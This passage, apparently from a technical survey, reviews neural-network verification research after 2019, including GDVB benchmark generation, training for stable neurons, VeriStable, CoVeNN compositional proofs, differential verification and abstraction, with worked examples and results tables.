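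Chance may account for part of that difference. Xu and colleagues later trained the same architecture ten times from different random weights and found that the number of properties Planet could settle varied among the copies. Shriver and colleagues appear to have trained each student only once.

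## After 2019: benchmark generation, easier-to-verify training and proofs about the original network

In 2020, R4V's four developers built it into GDVB, a program that generates test problems for comparing verifiers. Researchers had mostly chosen their own test problems, and Xu and colleagues warned that such a selection can be biased. GDVB instead starts from one hard problem and varies it systematically.

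### Test problems made by distillation

A problem consists of a network and a property. GDVB varies seven factors that can affect a verifier's performance: the numbers of neurons, fully connected layers and convolutional layers, the size of the input image, the range of its values, and the size and position of the set of inputs that the property covers. With five or six settings per factor, there are 112,500 combinations, including some that make no workable network. GDVB picks a small selection in which every workable pair of settings still occurs at least once. For three factors with two settings each, four problems are enough instead of eight:

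| Neurons | Convolutional layers | Fully connected layers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% |

R4V then builds the networks. For the third row, it starts from DAVE-2, drops two of the four hidden fully connected layers at random, and scales the remaining layers to leave about half the neurons. It trains the resulting network to imitate DAVE-2.

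Distillation has a different purpose here than in 2019. It keeps the networks similarly accurate so that differences in accuracy do not distort the comparison of verifiers. R4V cannot prove how far a student departs from its teacher, but this does no harm here because no student has to substitute for DAVE-2.

GDVB generated 44 problems from DAVE-2, and Xu and colleagues trained five copies of each network from different random weights. They gave each of nine verifiers up to four hours per problem, counting four settings of ERAN and two versions of BaB as separate verifiers. Neurify settled the most problems, averaging 19.2 of the 44, followed by ERAN with DeepPoly at 18.4. No other verifier averaged more than 10.2. Reluplex averaged 4.4 and Planet 3.4, and neither version of BaB settled any.

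Generating and training the DAVE-2 networks took 158 hours. The 2025 paper on ReluSplitter, a benchmark generator, criticizes making benchmarks this way because retraining or distilling networks takes a lot of computation and the correct answers to the resulting problems are often unknown. If no current verifier can solve a problem, nobody can tell whether a future verifier's answer to it is right.

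ReluSplitter makes an existing verification problem harder without retraining the network or changing the answer. It looks for stable neurons, which are ReLUs that are always on or always off for the inputs the property covers. A verifier never has to split these, so ReluSplitter makes them unstable. This is possible because different ReLUs can compute the same output. If a neuron's sum z always lies between 2 and 6, the neuron is always on and outputs z. The expression 4 + max(z − 4, 0) − max(4 − z, 0) gives the same output, but its two ReLUs can each be on or off.

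### Rewriting the problem instead of the network

Shriver's 2022 dissertation presents rewriting rules for properties, networks and models of a network's environment. Unlike R4V, these rules ensure that the verifier's answer maps back to the original problem.

Suppose a verifier accepts only upper limits on an output, and the property requires a steering angle between −5 and 15 degrees. The verifier can check that the angle is at most 15 and, after the output's sign is reversed, that the negated angle is at most 5. The original property holds if both checks succeed, and a counterexample to either one also violates the original property.

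R4V gives up this link to the original problem, but it can make the network much smaller. A rewrite that preserves the network's behaviour gets around a verifier's format restrictions, but a network that was too large to verify may still be too large.

### Training for stable neurons

The number of on/off patterns that a verifier may have to check depends only on the unstable neurons. This is one reason the total number of neurons predicted difficulty poorly in the 2019 tests. In *Training for Verification*, Xu, Mozumder and colleagues (2024) therefore tried to make more neurons stable during training. A neuron whose sum ranges from −0.2 to 2.2 can illustrate the three methods they compared.

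RS Loss, a method from earlier work, adds a term to the error that training minimizes. For a neuron whose sum ranges from l to u, the term is

−tanh(1 + l · u).

Because tanh is increasing, the term is lower when the neuron is stable, meaning l and u have the same sign. For the example neuron, the term is −tanh(0.56), or about −0.51. If training moves the range to 0.1 to 2.5, the term falls to about −0.85.

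Bias Shaping changes the bias directly. Adding 0.2 to the example neuron's bias shifts its range to 0–2.4, so it is always on. Stable Pruning instead removes neurons that are already close to stable, and further training lets the remaining neurons compensate.

All three methods need an estimate of each neuron's range during training. Xu, Mozumder and colleagues combined them with six ways of estimating it, which gave 18 "stabilizers". They trained three small image classifiers with each stabilizer where practical, then ran three leading verifiers, α,β-CROWN, MN-BaB and nnenum, on the trained networks. The verifiers checked 50 local robustness properties for each network, chosen to be neither easy to prove nor easy to refute.

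With the best combinations, verifiers solved up to 5.92 times as many problems as with ordinary training and ran up to 14 times faster, and test accuracy did not fall. In a network with six layers of 256 neurons, the best combination raised the share of stable neurons by 55 percentage points, leaving about 845 fewer neurons that a verifier might have to split.

Those are the best results, and the gains varied widely. The convolutional network's share of stable neurons rose by only about one percentage point, because most were already stable, and its speed-ups were modest. DAVE-2 and DroNet are also mostly convolutional and far larger than any network in the study, so the results for fully connected networks may not carry over to them.

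Other researchers have also tried to make networks easier to verify. *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (2024) describes a training method that encourages each neuron to keep the same on/off state for similar inputs. In *Towards Verification-Aware Knowledge Distillation for Neural-Network Controlled Systems*, Fan, Huang and colleagues make verifiability a goal of distillation itself by controlling how sharply the student's output can change when its input changes.

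All these methods produce a new network. In *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification*, Duong, Xu, Dwyer and colleagues (2024) point out that modifying a network to gain stable neurons does not verify the original network. The same applies to R4V, which Xu and Dwyer helped create.

Their verifier, VeriStable, looks for neurons that become stable during the proof, without changing the network. In the earlier three-neuron network, with neurons max(x, 0), max(x − 1, 0) and max(x − 2, 0), if the verifier assumes that the second neuron is on, x must be above 1, so the first must be on too. If it assumes that the second is off, x is at most 1, so the third must be off. Either way, the verifier has one fewer neuron to split.

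VeriStable extends an earlier verifier, NeuralSAT. With a limit of 15 minutes per problem, NeuralSAT solved 4 of 51 hard problems generated with GDVB, α,β-CROWN solved 40, and VeriStable solved 48. Detecting stable neurons alone raised NeuralSAT's total only to 6, and searching many branches in parallel alone raised it to 14. Combining the two raised it to 38, and restarting unproductive searches added the last ten.

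### Verifying the original network in parts

VeriStable reduces the search, but a large network can exhaust a verifier's memory early in the search. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with CoVeNN, which splits the original network into consecutive parts and passes them to an existing verifier one at a time.

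With one cut, the proof has two steps. The verifier first shows that every input covered by the property produces values within some range R at the cut, then that all values within R produce an acceptable output. Together, these steps prove the property for the whole network without retraining it or changing any weights.

R is hard to choose because it must be wide enough for the first step to succeed and narrow enough for the second. CoVeNN begins with a wide range that the verifier can guarantee, say −5 to 5 for a neuron at the cut. If the second step fails, CoVeNN searches for inputs that push the neuron's value as low and as high as possible. Suppose it finds values from −2 to 2. The true range must include these but may be wider, so CoVeNN tries a range in between, such as −3 to 3. If the verifier can guarantee only −4 to 4, CoVeNN uses that, which is still narrower than the original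 range. It repeats the process for up to four rounds.

Duong and colleagues tested CoVeNN on seven networks with 20 properties each. Four were image classifiers made of residual blocks, with the number of blocks in their names. The other three were autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it. Each attempt ran for up to an hour on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. The table shows how many properties each tool proved. CoVeNN used NeuralSAT as its underlying verifier.

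| Network | Neurons | Weights and biases | CoVeNN | NeuralSAT alone | α,β-CROWN alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE_BASE | 43,000 | 10,000 | 20 | 3 | 1 |
| VAE_WIDE | 86,000 | 39,000 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| VAE_DEEP | 44,000 | 15,000 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| RESNET6 | 283,000 | 113,000 | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| RESNET12 | 627,000 | 230,000 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| RESNET18 | 700,000 | 348,000 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| RESNET36 | 1,032,000 | 706,000 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
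| Total | | | 95 of 140 | 14 of 140 | 11 of 140 |

CoVeNN did not split RESNET6, which explains why it only matched NeuralSAT on that network. Its advantage on the larger classifiers came mainly from using less memory. In a separate test, both ordinary verifiers handled networks with up to nine residual blocks and ran out of memory at twelve.

Splitting can leave a true property unproved, however, because the range at a cut bounds each neuron separately. CoVeNN returns either a proof or "unknown", so a developer still needs another tool to find counterexamples.

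### Proving how far two networks can differ

A developer might still prefer to verify a small student if a proved limit on its difference from the teacher meant the result also applied to the teacher. Calculating each network's output range separately and comparing the two usually gives a loose limit. Suppose a neuron computes max(2x, 0) in one network and max(2.1x, 0) in the other, with x between −1 and 1. Their ranges are 0 to 2 and 0 to 2.1, so comparing them only limits the difference to 2.1.

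Differential verification directly tracks the difference between the two networks. Before the ReLU, the two sums differ by 0.1x, which is at most 0.1 in either direction. A ReLU never widens the gap between two numbers, so the outputs also differ by at most 0.1. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) presents VeryDiff, a tool that computes such bounds for whole networks. It represents the difference as a zonotope, a geometric shape that describes how several values vary together. This approach suits proofs that two networks' numerical outputs, such as steering angles, differ by no more than a set amount, but it did not help to prove that two classifiers always choose the same class.

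A simpler formula shows how the difference can grow from layer to layer. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) uses this kind of bound to compare a network with a pruned version of itself, in which some weights are zero. Let eₗ be the largest possible difference between matching neurons in layer l. Then

eₗ ≤ aₗ · eₗ₋₁ + dₗ · hₗ₋₁.

Here aₗ is the largest sum of the absolute weights entering any one neuron of the pruned layer. The same calculation on the changes in the weights gives dₗ, and hₗ₋₁ is the largest absolute value that the original network's previous layer can produce. The first term accounts for differences inherited from the previous layer, and the second for those that the changed weights add.

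Suppose that a is 3, d is 0.01 and h is 5 in every layer, and both networks receive the same input. The difference is at most 0.05 after one layer, 0.2 after two and 0.65 after three. Each layer adds only 0.05 of its own, but after five layers the limit is 6.05, which can be too loose to use even if it is valid.

Suppose each of a classifier's scores differs by at most e between the student and the teacher. The result then carries over to the teacher if the student's highest score leads all others by more than 2e, because the teacher's value for that score could be e lower and its value for another score e higher.

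R4V's students are badly suited to this technique. Differential methods give tighter bounds when two networks have the same architecture and similar weights, according to *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026), which extends VeryDiff to networks whose activation functions have been replaced by polynomials. R4V removes layers and trains the student from new random weights, so there may be no matching neurons to compare. Pruning the teacher would make the difference easier to bound, but the pruned network might still be too hard to verify.

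Statistical guarantees are a weaker alternative to proofs about the original network. Indri, Blohm and colleagues (2024), in *Distillation Based Robustness Verification with PAC Guarantees*, use a student's verified robustness to draw conclusions about its teacher, which is close to what R4V lacked. A PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee allows a small error and a small chance of failure, so it is not a proof for every input. *Faithful Knowledge Distillation* (2023) presents empirical and certified methods for checking whether a student is as confident as its teacher near known examples.

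*MUC-G4* (2025) describes a method that reuses parts of a proof about the original network to verify a compressed version. Many of these parts remained valid when compression only reduced the precision of the weights. Pruning changed the neurons' behaviour more, and verifying the pruned network took more computation.

### Smaller networks whose proofs carry over

Abstraction also replaces a network with a smaller one, but builds it so that a proof about the smaller network also holds for the original. For a proof of an upper limit on an output, for example, the smaller network's output must never be below the original's.

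Suppose two neurons receive v₁ and v₂, which come from ReLUs and are therefore never negative. The neurons compute a = max(2v₁ − v₂, 0) and b = max(v₁ + v₂, 0), and the output is a + 3b. Taking the larger of each pair of incoming weights gives a single neuron, c = max(2v₁ + v₂, 0). Since c is at least as large as both a and b, 4c is at least a + 3b.

If v₁ and v₂ are at most 1, the smaller network's output is at most 12, so the original's is too. The original's true maximum is 7. A limit of 10 would therefore hold for the original but not for the smaller network, and the verifier would have to undo the merger or try a less drastic one. Unlike an R4V student, the smaller network needs no training and may be useless for steering, because it only has to bound the original's output.

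In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues aim to produce proofs that can be checked, so that users don't have to take the verifier's result on trust. They divide the task into proving that the smaller network is correct and proving that the abstraction is sound. R4V provides only the first proof.

### Could a current verifier handle DAVE-2 or DroNet?

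Nobody seems to have published results for a current verifier on the unmodified DAVE-2 or DroNet. The annual verifier competition, VNN-COMP, gives only indirect evidence. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the sixth competition, and *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) announced a seventh for July 2026 in Lisbon. By 2024, the competition's deepest network had 21 layers. Success in the competition does not always mean that a verifier can handle hard problems. Xu, Mozumder and colleagues found that verifiers could settle 89% of the 2022 problems within 30 seconds, mostly with rough estimates or quick searches for counterexamples.

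The CoVeNN tests suggest that architecture is no longer an obstacle to verifying DAVE-2 or DroNet. NeuralSAT alone proved 11 properties of RESNET6, which has more than three times as many neurons as DAVE-2 and twice as many residual blocks as DroNet. In their conference slides, Duong and colleagues also list VGG, a well-known image classifier, among the "small" networks that verifiers can handle.

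It is less certain that a verifier could prove the properties from the 2019 tests. The classifiers in the CoVeNN tests take images of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 colour values, while DAVE-2 takes 30,000 values and DroNet 40,000. If all of these values can change, many more neurons may become unstable. Networks with fewer neurons can also be hard to verify. NeuralSAT proved only 3 of 20 properties of the smallest autoencoder, which has about half as many neurons as DAVE-2. A current verifier could probably process both driving networks, but might still return "unknown" for many of the 30 properties.
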